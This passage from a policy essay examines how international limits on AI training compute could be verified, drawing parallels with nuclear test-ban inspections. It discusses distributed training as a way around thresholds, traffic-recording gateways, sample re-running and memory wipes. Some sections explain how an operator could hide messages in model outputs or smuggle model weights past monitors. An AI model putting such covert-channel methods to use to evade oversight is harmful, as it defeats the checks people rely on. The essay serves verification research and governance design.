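| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

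The last column is lower because memory limits the size of the model. *FoMoE* (2026) makes the same point: the site with the least memory sets the maximum model size. A cheat who wants to use more computation must train an undersized model on more text, and each additional page improves the model less. Rahman notes that developers often train small models this way on purpose because they are cheaper to run, so the column's figures are somewhat too low.

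Even so, it undercuts his conclusion that scattered chips could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The most expensive network in the table, at $3.8 billion, would match an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. A tenfold increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120. The larger network would have about 75,000 H100s, which could do 19 times the computation Rahman attributes to them if they ran steadily for two years. Losses from drift explain only part of the difference, so in his model the chips must spend most of their time waiting for data.

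The conclusion is much stronger at lower compute thresholds. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, and two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could exceed it with almost no loss of quality. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that level takes $31 million in the simulation, about three times what the same run would cost in one place.

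Rahman acknowledges that he extrapolates. He fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many groups. He also assumed that the cheat has tens of trillions of words and word fragments of good text, more than developers have so far collected from the open web. The two-year run assumes that an agreement has already slowed everyone else down. At today's pace, by his formula, a newer project would overtake the run after about four and a half months. He finds that six-month runs could still exceed the thresholds, but would produce worse models.

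### The same ability from less computation

Better algorithms offer another way to hide a run, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cited a roughly threefold yearly fall, so developers can train more capable models each year without crossing a fixed compute threshold. The nuclear equivalent would be a bomb designer who learned from a 1-kiloton test what had once taken 3 kilotons.

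*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same figure, as does Rahman for today's conditions. This is weak confirmation, because both rely on the same 2024 study of algorithmic progress. Rahman assumes 1.5-fold for a world under an agreement that restricts research. The two rates give very different results over time.

| Years after a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is set | Computation needed for the same ability, at 1.5-fold a year | At threefold a year |
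|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 |

The two effects multiply. A model that needs the equivalent of an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take a $3.8 billion scattered network today. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same model would need about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which by Rahman's table takes seven sites and some $6 million. With 1.5-fold annual progress, it would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and cost between $91 million and $441 million. An agreement's success may therefore depend more on whether it slows research than on how well buildings are monitored. The calculation assumes that the cheat gets the new methods from published work or its own researchers.

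Seferis and Fist recommend that governments revisit the thresholds regularly. Lowering a threshold brings in many more small and mostly harmless runs, a problem familiar from seismology.

### How inspectors might catch a scattered run

MIRI conceded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) that its proposed agreement had a loophole. The agreement already forbade linking small sites into one training run, but "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", and anyone caught with one small site could deny that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI now wants states to register clusters by memory as well as computing power, because memory limits the size of the model. It estimated that this would nearly double a cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper the following month keeps the fivefold increase in sites but estimates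 the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that such a network could stay secret. The agreement would begin by locating most existing chips, informants would have legal protection, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. MIRI also reasons that a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each. But Rahman's largest network has 4,706 sites. The one for 10^25 FLOP has 34, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit, and a government could staff 34 sites with people it trusts.

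Rahman's own ratings are more cautious, especially about states, which are what the adversary argument is about.

| Method | Against companies and other private groups | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
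| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

He rates no method highly against a state, but he thinks several together would make scattered runs detectable again. He notes that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year from 2011, far more than the seven visits Kennedy sought.

Scattering the chips also gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. Suppose inspectors have a list of 10,000 small sites that might hold AI chips, and visit 18 at random each year. If 34 of those sites were part of the secret training run, the inspectors would have a 6 percent chance of visiting at least one in a year. With 170 sites, the chance would be 27 percent, and with 4,706 they would be almost certain to visit one. But they would still have to show that the sixteen chips in a room were part of something larger.

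Seferis and Fist are more optimistic because they consider a different kind of cheating, "compute structuring," in which a customer splits a large training run into smaller jobs to stay under a threshold. The term comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how much each customer uses and how fast data moves between machines. Under the proposed scheme, these companies would flag any job that might be training, then add up a customer's successive jobs and any parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total passed the threshold, someone would inspect. Seferis and Fist argue that disguise would not help much, since a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computation it needs.

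They identify one case in which the scheme fails, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data. Their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when researchers had tried such training only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is some 70 times larger, but its training still produced a lot of traffic. By the calculation above, each group sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes and received nearly 40, while an ordinary training job sends almost nothing to the outside. A cloud company that looked would probably notice this traffic.

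The larger problem is that the scheme depends on fewer than ten cloud companies keeping honest records and sharing them across borders. It could catch a firm trying to avoid its own country's law, but not a government that trains on its own chips, because that government would not be a cloud customer.

### How close is the parallel with the big hole?

Muffling a bomb in a cavity and spreading out a training run are both sound ideas in principle, and researchers first tried both at small scale. Project Cowboy's largest charge was less than a ton of TNT, about a thousandth of a 1-kiloton bomb, and Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the computation in a 10^26 run. Test results moved the estimates in opposite directions. In the first nuclear test of a cavity, the muffling was about a quarter of what RAND had predicted. Covenant-72B compressed its updates nearly ten times as much as Rahman's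 simulator had assumed, with little loss of quality, and Rahman raised the simulator's compression setting from 16 to 150.

The physics of rock explains part of that difference, because it limits a cavity's muffling to a factor of about 70 in salt. Nobody has found a comparable limit for low-communication training, though drift between copies of the model may impose one. Developers also have lawful reasons to keep improving low-communication training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites because no single place could easily supply the electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such companies from communities that train models together over the internet. Neither group needs to hide, whereas only weapons programmes and monitoring agencies wanted a better way to muffle a bomb.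 A government therefore cannot treat a split training run as evidence of cheating, and it has little prospect of stopping the research.

In both cases, hiding the activity makes it more expensive and leaves other traces. A secret tester had to dispose of millions of cubic metres of brine, and a secret developer has to buy extra chips, house them in many places and employ people to maintain them. But the volume of a cavity grows in proportion to the yield, while the cost of a scattered run grows far faster than its computation. Scattering a run is therefore most useful to a cheat just above a low threshold, and least useful at the frontier.

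A critic could quote Rahman's $31 million figure as proof that no limit on AI can be checked, much as critics of the test ban used the big hole. The figure leaves out the quality penalty and the two years, just as the claim that a 300-kiloton bomb could look like 1 kiloton left out the 340-metre cavity. MIRI published its estimate to fix an agreement it supports, and Bethe had similarly proposed closer seismic stations to catch muffled tests.

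Wasil and colleagues recommended trials of evasion, which would be much easier to run for distributed training than for a nuclear test in a salt dome. A government could pay one team to train a model on scattered chips and another to try to find it. None of the distributed runs so far has tested whether hidden training can be detected, because their organisers were not hiding. Covenant-72B registered its participants on a public blockchain, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard.

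Officials can count chips at the factory, which they could never do with holes in the ground, but counting helps less with smaller training runs. The 75,000 chips needed for 10^26 FLOP are about 4 percent of China's estimated stock, so a careful count might miss them but could not miss many times that number. The 34 sites needed for 10^25 FLOP hold about 540 chips in total, or 0.03 percent of the stock, and no count would be that exact. Rahman says that location checks cannot be added to many of the chips already sold. This problem would last until those chips wear out, and in the meantime better software would reduce the number a cheat needs.

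## Inspecting a data centre without taking its secrets

By counting chips and visiting rooms, inspectors can confirm that a declared data centre holds the hardware on its list, but they cannot tell what the hardware is doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or analyse satellite pictures for an army. To find out which, inspectors have to learn something about the work, and they will probably learn more than they need to. Soviet officials complained about this for decades. Researchers are now trying to design checks for AI that reveal only whether a data centre's operator has kept the rules.

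### The price of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) calls the problem a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal has to reveal enough for one side to trust that it would detect cheating, but not so much that the other side becomes easier to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides will not agree, even when both would be better off without an arms race.

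Both superpowers saw early that inspections could expose military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman document in their online appendix. In 1951 the CIA warned that inspections would give each side "collateral" information, such as the quality of the other's weapons and training, and advised limiting them to protect American secrets. A 1963 American government paper judged that the main Soviet fear was military, because inspectors travelling the country might find targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The United States had similar worries, and sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own soil, confident that Moscow would refuse.

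Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side, the temptation to cheat, is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds (λ), times the gain from having the new weapons (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left side is what the cheat risks. S is what the two rivals save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the cheat loses its share of S if the arming succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the other rival notices anyway (which has a chance of τ).

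Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 40 and k is 1, so the temptation is 3. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of noticing (τ) | Savings from a deal (S) | What a cheat risks | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0.2 | 10 | 2.8 | No |
| Inspectors who learn little else | 0.5 | 8 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Inspectors who learn a lot else | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 | No |

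When inspectors learn more, their knowledge makes an attack cheaper and more likely to succeed. This lowers savings and gives the state that sent them less reason to keep the peace. In the last row, inspectors catch far more cheating than outside monitoring would, but a deal is no easier to reach.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so investigating it would have shown inspectors how to reach him. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

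The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows one way to inspect a site without exposing its secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled for a sensor at one missile factory, which showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

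The theory assumes that both governments would gain from the limit and disagree only over how to check it. It therefore explains little about the American weapons laboratories, which wanted to keep testing no matter what inspectors could see. But it fits the partial ban of 1963, which covered explosions that each side could mostly monitor from outside the other's territory.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might learn while checking that a training run stayed below a threshold: how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even summary reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the inspecting government could store them and analyse them years later with better AI. In 1963 much of the danger lay in what inspectors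 would see on their way to a site, but in a data centre the code, data and finished model that best prove what a run did are themselves secret.

### Narrower cables

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a check that requires no access to a data centre's data. At sites meant only to run finished models, it would physically remove the very fast network that links the racks, the cabinets that hold several dozen chips each. Racks use this network to exchange updates during training. A second network brings in users' questions and takes out the answers. Its speed would also have to be capped, or the racks could exchange updates over it instead.

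Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack. If each of a rack's 72 chips produced 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, the text would come to well under 1 megabyte a second. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would be a terabyte and take 28 hours to send. The inspector needs to see only the wiring and the device that enforces the cap.

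Low-communication training weakens this check. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, the same update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If a rack trained for five minutes between updates, the run would take about ten times as long as usual. A cheat could still finish the run, and better compression would shorten the delay. Such a cap would also rule out some lawful uses that need far more capacity than text does, such as producing video or running AI agents that watch a computer screen.

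### Recording the traffic

A second check uses hashes to record everything that enters and leaves the site, in a form that the inspector cannot read and the operator cannot change. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash.

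Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how such a recorder might work:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message, such as arbitrary identification numbers and padding. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
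3. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
4. The operator stores the contents. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching contents to a secure checking facility, where machines examine them and the inspector's staff never see them.

If the operator alters a stored file, its hash no longer matches. If the gateway sends the inspector anything besides hashes, the operator can see it, because a glass splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy of the same light. To produce the random numbers for step 2, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other controls.

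The weak point is the text that the site sends out. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so a model may give different answers to the same question. An operator could exploit this to hide a secret message in the choice between two almost equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry about a kilobit a day.

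Software that always gives exactly the same answer to the same input would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues write that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in April 2026 and reports little loss of speed. They do not try to limit hidden messages coming in.

### Re-running a sample

A hash shows that the operator has not altered a record, but not that the record is true. An operator could label part of a training run as a customer's question and answer. To catch this, a checking server reruns the declared model on the recorded question with the same settings and compares the result with the recorded answer.

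The difficulty is deciding who should own the server. If it belongs to the inspector's side, the operator has to hand over its model and its customers' questions, and will want to restrict what the server can send out. A leak of one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to transmit a one-terabyte model, but only about 16 seconds to transmit a page of text describing a new training method. If the operator owns the server, the secrets are safer, but the inspector cannot read the program it runs and would have to judge a job by its size. Answering a question takes a few megabytes of input at most, whereas a single step of training a trillion-parameter model needs terabytes.

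A matching answer also shows only that the declared program ran, and that program might be disguised training. One remedy is to allow only approved programs and models.

Re-running everything would take at least as much computing power as the site has, so the server checks a random sample. Suppose the server has 1 percent of the site's computing power but needs ten times as much computation per job, because it has to imitate the operator's chips on different ones. It can then re-run one job in 1,000. If a cheat enters *n* false jobs, the chance that the server misses all of them is 0.999 to the power *n*.

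| False jobs | Chance that the server re-runs at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

On average, an operator who enters false jobs will be caught on the thousandth. A thousand jobs can do very little useful work if the rules limit the size of each one. Without a limit, the operator could enter a whole training run as one job and have a 99.9 percent chance of escaping detection. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens, which a chip can process in about five seconds at the speed given above. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 50 billion such jobs. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model as false answers would take about 47 million jobs, even if every token carried the maximum of about 17 bits, and the server would re-run about 47,000 of them.

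### Why one in a thousand beats seven in seventy-five

The Kennedy administration's seven inspections among 75 unidentified events would have had a 9 percent chance of catching a single secret test. The server checks a share almost a hundred times smaller, yet it is practically certain to catch the training run, because the chance of catching a cheat depends on the sampling rate multiplied by the number of violations. A bomb designer can learn something from one explosion, so a cheat in 1963 had to escape inspection only once or twice, whereas a developer who passes off training as ordinary jobs has to escape it billions of times.

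There is also no yearly limit on how often inspectors can use the server. The operator has to store its records for as long as the agreement requires, so an inspector who learns of a new way to cheat could go back and check last year's traffic for it.

Sampling on this scale will produce false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues' site of 200,000 chips would handle about 3.5 billion jobs of 10,000 tokens a day, and the server would re-run about 3.5 million of them. If hardware faults spoiled one honest re-run in a million, the inspector would see three or four mismatches a day. These would resemble the unidentified events of the test-ban talks, but a cheat could not hide a large run among them. To finish the example run in 100 days, the site would have to enter 500 million false jobs a day, and the server would catch about 500,000 of them. A much smaller violation could still pass for a fault,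 so the two sides would need to agree beforehand how many mismatches should start an investigation.

These odds apply only to declared sites, because the server draws its sample from a record that doesn't include hidden ones. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared chips.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. It could let an inspector check a model's recorded answers without the operator handing over any secrets. The operator first publishes a hash of its model. When the inspector picks a recorded answer, the operator computes a proof that the model with this hash produces that answer to the recorded question. The inspector checks the proof without seeing the model. Current systems usually reveal the model's general design, such as the number of layers,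 but hide its parameters.

The drawback is that a proof takes much longer than the computation it covers, more than a million times as long in trials on very small models. Sampling makes the method more practical. If the operator set aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one job in a billion, or about three a day at the site described above. Over the 100 days of the example run, the inspector would ask for about 350 proofs, and the operator could not produce about 50 of them.

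Such a sparse sample is much worse at catching smaller violations. Smuggling out a model would take 47 million false answers, and the inspector would have only about a 5 percent chance of picking even one of them. Proofs for long conversations might also take more computation, because they may have to cover all the earlier text. Programming mistakes are another risk, and have let people prove false statements with such systems in the past. As with re-running, the inspector still needs a rule for deciding which programs count as training.

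### Work that never leaves the building

The traffic recorder records only traffic that crosses the site's boundary. An operator could claim that some chips were idle, train a model on them and keep the model on site. Cankaya and colleagues say that their gateway prevents the results of secret work from being removed but does not directly prevent the work itself. They are also studying recorders for the fast internal network.

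Another remedy is to make the operator erase the chips' memory regularly. Training changes a model gradually over weeks, and wiping a rack every day and reloading an approved model would remove those changes. The operator could try to copy the changed model out before each wipe and back in afterwards, but under the cable limit, moving a one-terabyte model would take 28 hours each way.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an inspector can prove that a machine has erased its memory. The inspector sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to compute enough numbers to overwrite its entire memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random places and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. The processor the company tested could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time. Recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536, so the machine can answer in time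 only if it has kept the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

Amodo Design, an engineering firm, tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. It estimates from the results that wiping the working memory of one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, because the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes or so. Filling 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could therefore take more than 24 hours.

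Nobody has wiped a whole rack, so the 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one drive. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the wipe, but the firm has not tested that yet. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 percent of the operator's working time, while one of 24 hours would take up all of it. Engineers might avoid the problem by keeping disks outside the racks. A little memory would remain unwiped in any case, because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe, and network switches have their own memory.

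### How close this is to use

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty would have to cover even secret military uses. Their scheme needs purpose-built recording hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where machines could check confidential records. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years.

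The forecast comes from people who want such systems to exist. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the report, had already written about chip tracking with Thiergart, and his co-author Miles Brundage worked on the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues. The report's cautious technical assumptions make the forecast more credible, but the five-year estimate depends on governments starting the work.

Another approach relies on the chips themselves, some of which can already issue a signed statement of what code they are running, or run it in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes these technologies as a patchwork that engineers could extend to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. Rival states would have difficulty trusting the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey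 of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single one was enough against a highly capable adversary, so they designed their recorder around glass splitters.

The team has not yet built the recorder. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre can carry 100,000. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed. One server running a model, one recorder and one checking server would be enough for a first trial. The team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

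Such a trial would still not test the checks against a hostile government. Nobody has shown that any of them works when one state owns the building and a rival state is trying to inspect it, and Daley calls the idea that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from secrets in that setting "conjecture". The operator might send signals by radio, through the power lines or by varying the building's heat, so the recorder is useful only if someone guards the site and watches for these other channels.

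The designs therefore keep inspectors away from the data but not out of the building, so a government might still object to their presence for the reasons Khrushchev gave. Khrushchev could not choose where tremors occurred, but a government can choose where to build its data centres, and Harack and colleagues advise keeping them away from sensitive sites where possible.

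## Would better detection settle the argument about AI?

Even if engineers built the recorder, registries listed nearly every chip, and inspectors could enter any suspicious building, a government would still have to decide how much cheating might go undetected and whether it could accept that. In August 2026 Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued that this is a political decision, and that for AI each attempt to settle it with better monitoring may make the decision harder.

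### How much doubt a government will accept

Daley begins with the dispute over three inspections or seven. He writes that no technical expert had derived either number, and that each was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it should accept. This describes the final gap well, but not how the Americans arrived at seven. They had asked for about 20 until better earthquake counts showed that far fewer events would remain unidentified. Much of the reduction in the American request was therefore due to better evidence, but more evidence was unlikely to close the remaining gap of four.

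Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification for the general point. Every instrument has a smallest explosion it can detect and a measurable rate of false alarms, and knowing these limits narrows the range of reasonable opinion. Politicians then decide how much remaining risk they can tolerate, and call verification "adequate" when it meets their standard. In the test-ban years several standards applied at once, from the fifty percent chance of discovery that some officials thought would deter Moscow to the nearly foolproof system that Senator Dodd demanded.

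People can also choose their assumptions to suit the answer they want. Both sides in the quarrel over the big hole used real physics. Opponents of a ban, Daley writes, assumed whatever made cheating easiest and treated any remaining chance of it as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and what a cheat would lose if caught.

He expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. Governments would have to agree on how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to catch, how quickly and reliably they must catch it, and how to add up the compute used in a run split across many sites. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements." It will be hard to tell them apart, because people who want to repair an agreement can raise the same objections as people who want to wreck it.

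What worries Daley most is that these problems may feed one another:

1. A state that fears spying limits what foreign monitors may see.
2. The other side sees less, so it has more doubt about whether the state is keeping the agreement.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

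AI would speed this up, because software that can find a forbidden training run in monitoring data can also find secrets in it.

This loop did not appear in the test-ban talks. Better seismology let the United States ask for fewer inspections, because distant instruments did more of the monitoring without anyone entering the Soviet Union. The loop arises only when outsiders cannot judge a technology from a distance. Daley cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and the fermenters of the biotechnology industry, which may hold beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. Data centres fall between the two, because outsiders can find the big ones but cannot see what the chips are doing. The loop is therefore a real danger for inspections inside declared data centres, but much less of one for counting chips at the factory.

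Daley's remedy for the fear of spying is what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. The recorder that passes on only hashes is one such design. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow checking tasks, which falls far short of securing a whole system against a hostile state.

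To slow the demands for stricter proof, Daley wants experts to test ways of cheating before negotiating positions harden. They would agree beforehand on what a cheat could do, disclose who was paying them, repeat each other's trials and publish the uncertainty in their results. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty. Technical Working Group 2 had only a few weeks in 1959, and by then each delegation had a position to defend. Daley thinks two decades would be too long for AI, and suggests short, repeated trials that might begin unofficially.

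### What a hidden lead would be worth

The adversary argument's third premise is that any secret gains from cheating would matter. A few hidden tests of small devices would rarely have upset the balance between two countries with hydrogen bombs. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If the winner of an AI race could keep its lead for good, the two sides would have no such basis for agreement.

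Daley's own proposal is modest for this reason. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. This appeals to a government that fears a surprise, but one that expects to win and keep its lead has no reason to give its rival notice. Daley therefore assumes that neither side can be sure a short lead would last.

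Counting chips cannot show whether better detection would settle the argument. In *The Race to What*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities a Chinese lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also doubts that a slight advantage in one model would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

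Current estimates put the American lead in AI at months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead of that size would matter a great deal if AI systems began to do most AI research, since the leader might then pull further ahead every week. It would matter much less if the follower stayed about six months behind.

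Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal shows how much depends on this. Rearranged, it gives the largest gain from successful cheating, *G*, that a deal can withstand:

G = ([λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S + k) / λ

As before, λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds, τ is the chance that the rival notices a failed attempt, S is what the two sides save by having a deal, and k is the cost of trying. The table uses the same invented values as the earlier example, S = 8 and k = 1.

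| Chance of noticing a failed attempt (τ) | Largest gain the deal withstands if 10% of attempts succeed | Largest gain if 3% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 171 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 300 |

If one secret attempt in ten succeeds, a deal can hold only if the gain from success is at most 90, even when the rival notices every failure. If a lasting lead in AI were worth 200, better detection of failed attempts could not save the deal. Making success rarer could save it, so detection is most useful when it comes early enough to stop a project.

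The two most detailed proposals treat the third premise in opposite ways. Plan A keeps the gain from cheating small, because monitored models continue to improve. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would stop frontier training, so the gain from cheating would be large. It must therefore make cheating very unlikely to succeed, which is why it sets a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites and restricts research.

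### Finding out in time

The fourth premise is that other countries would learn of the cheating too late to respond. Daley writes that if monitors discover a forbidden training run after its owners have finished and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning."

A training run lasts long enough for monitors to give a warning. Suppose monitors have the same chance each day of noticing an undeclared run, and the other side then needs some weeks to demand a visit, argue over it and act. The daily chances in this table are invented, and the lower one is for scattered chips, which are harder to find.

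| Run | Chance of noticing it each day | Noticed before it ends | Noticed with 30 days left | Noticed with 90 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 H100e for 100 days | 1% | 63% | 51% | 10% |
| 58,000 H100e for 50 days | 1% | 39% | 18% | 0% |
| Scattered sites for two years | 0.2% | 77% | 75% | 72% |

For the 100-day run, cutting the response time from 90 days to 30 raises the chance of acting in time from 10 percent to 51. With a 90-day response, monitors would have to be almost seven times as likely to notice the run each day to reach the same chance. A cheat with plenty of chips can also escape by finishing the run sooner, although a site twice as large should be easier to find, and the table doesn't account for that. Scattering the chips makes a cheat harder to find on any one day, but the run then has to stay hidden for two years.

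Daley therefore asks for checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections and then the loss of access to the other side's market.

Prompt detection does not stop a government from openly breaking an agreement, just as it could not stop the Soviet Union from ending the moratorium in 1961. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations." They would respond to those with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans and, if these fail, rely on countries to disrupt the offender's project by other means. A government that doubts its allies would go that far has reason to refuse the agreement even if it trusts the monitoring.

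### A measure that wears out

A limit on yield restricts the explosion itself, whereas a compute threshold restricts a model's abilities only indirectly, by limiting one ingredient. The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to restrict the same abilities. Seismologists could detect smaller tests as their instruments improved, but chip inspectors would have to keep improving their methods just to enforce the same limit on abilities.

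Developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better when they use more computing power to answer. A rule about training would not cover this. Daley still defends monitoring compute for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that others can observe before the model is finished. He treats compute as a warning sign that governments will have to replace as the technology changes.

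Scher and colleagues try to stop this erosion by restricting the research that causes it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Questioning a government's scientists about their ideas is more intrusive than anything the Americans proposed in Geneva.

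Plan A would also slow research, but it would require researchers to publish their work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement responded to the worry that someone might discover a method that needs hardly any chips. The commenter said, without giving a source, that about nine-tenths of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute for experiments. If that is right, monitoring chips also restrains research, and if it is wrong, a threshold may not last long.

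### What happened when inspectors started small

Nuclear inspections have a better record than the test-ban dispute might suggest. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of treaty, the strongest verification system had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Weaker early systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first focused on sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite the agency's inspectors. Governments then strengthened the system considerably.

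A record with no known failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because successful cheating would not appear in it. The United States has since accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. If the accusation is true, the test escaped the monitoring system that Baker rated the strongest of its kind.

Baker concluded that the main difficulties of checking AI training could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had already handled. States might object to revealing where their data centres are, for example, but Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To reduce the difficulties that far, engineers would have to find affordable ways of inspecting chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they wanted to. The strongest nuclear verification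 systems had all grown from weaker ones. Inspectors covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

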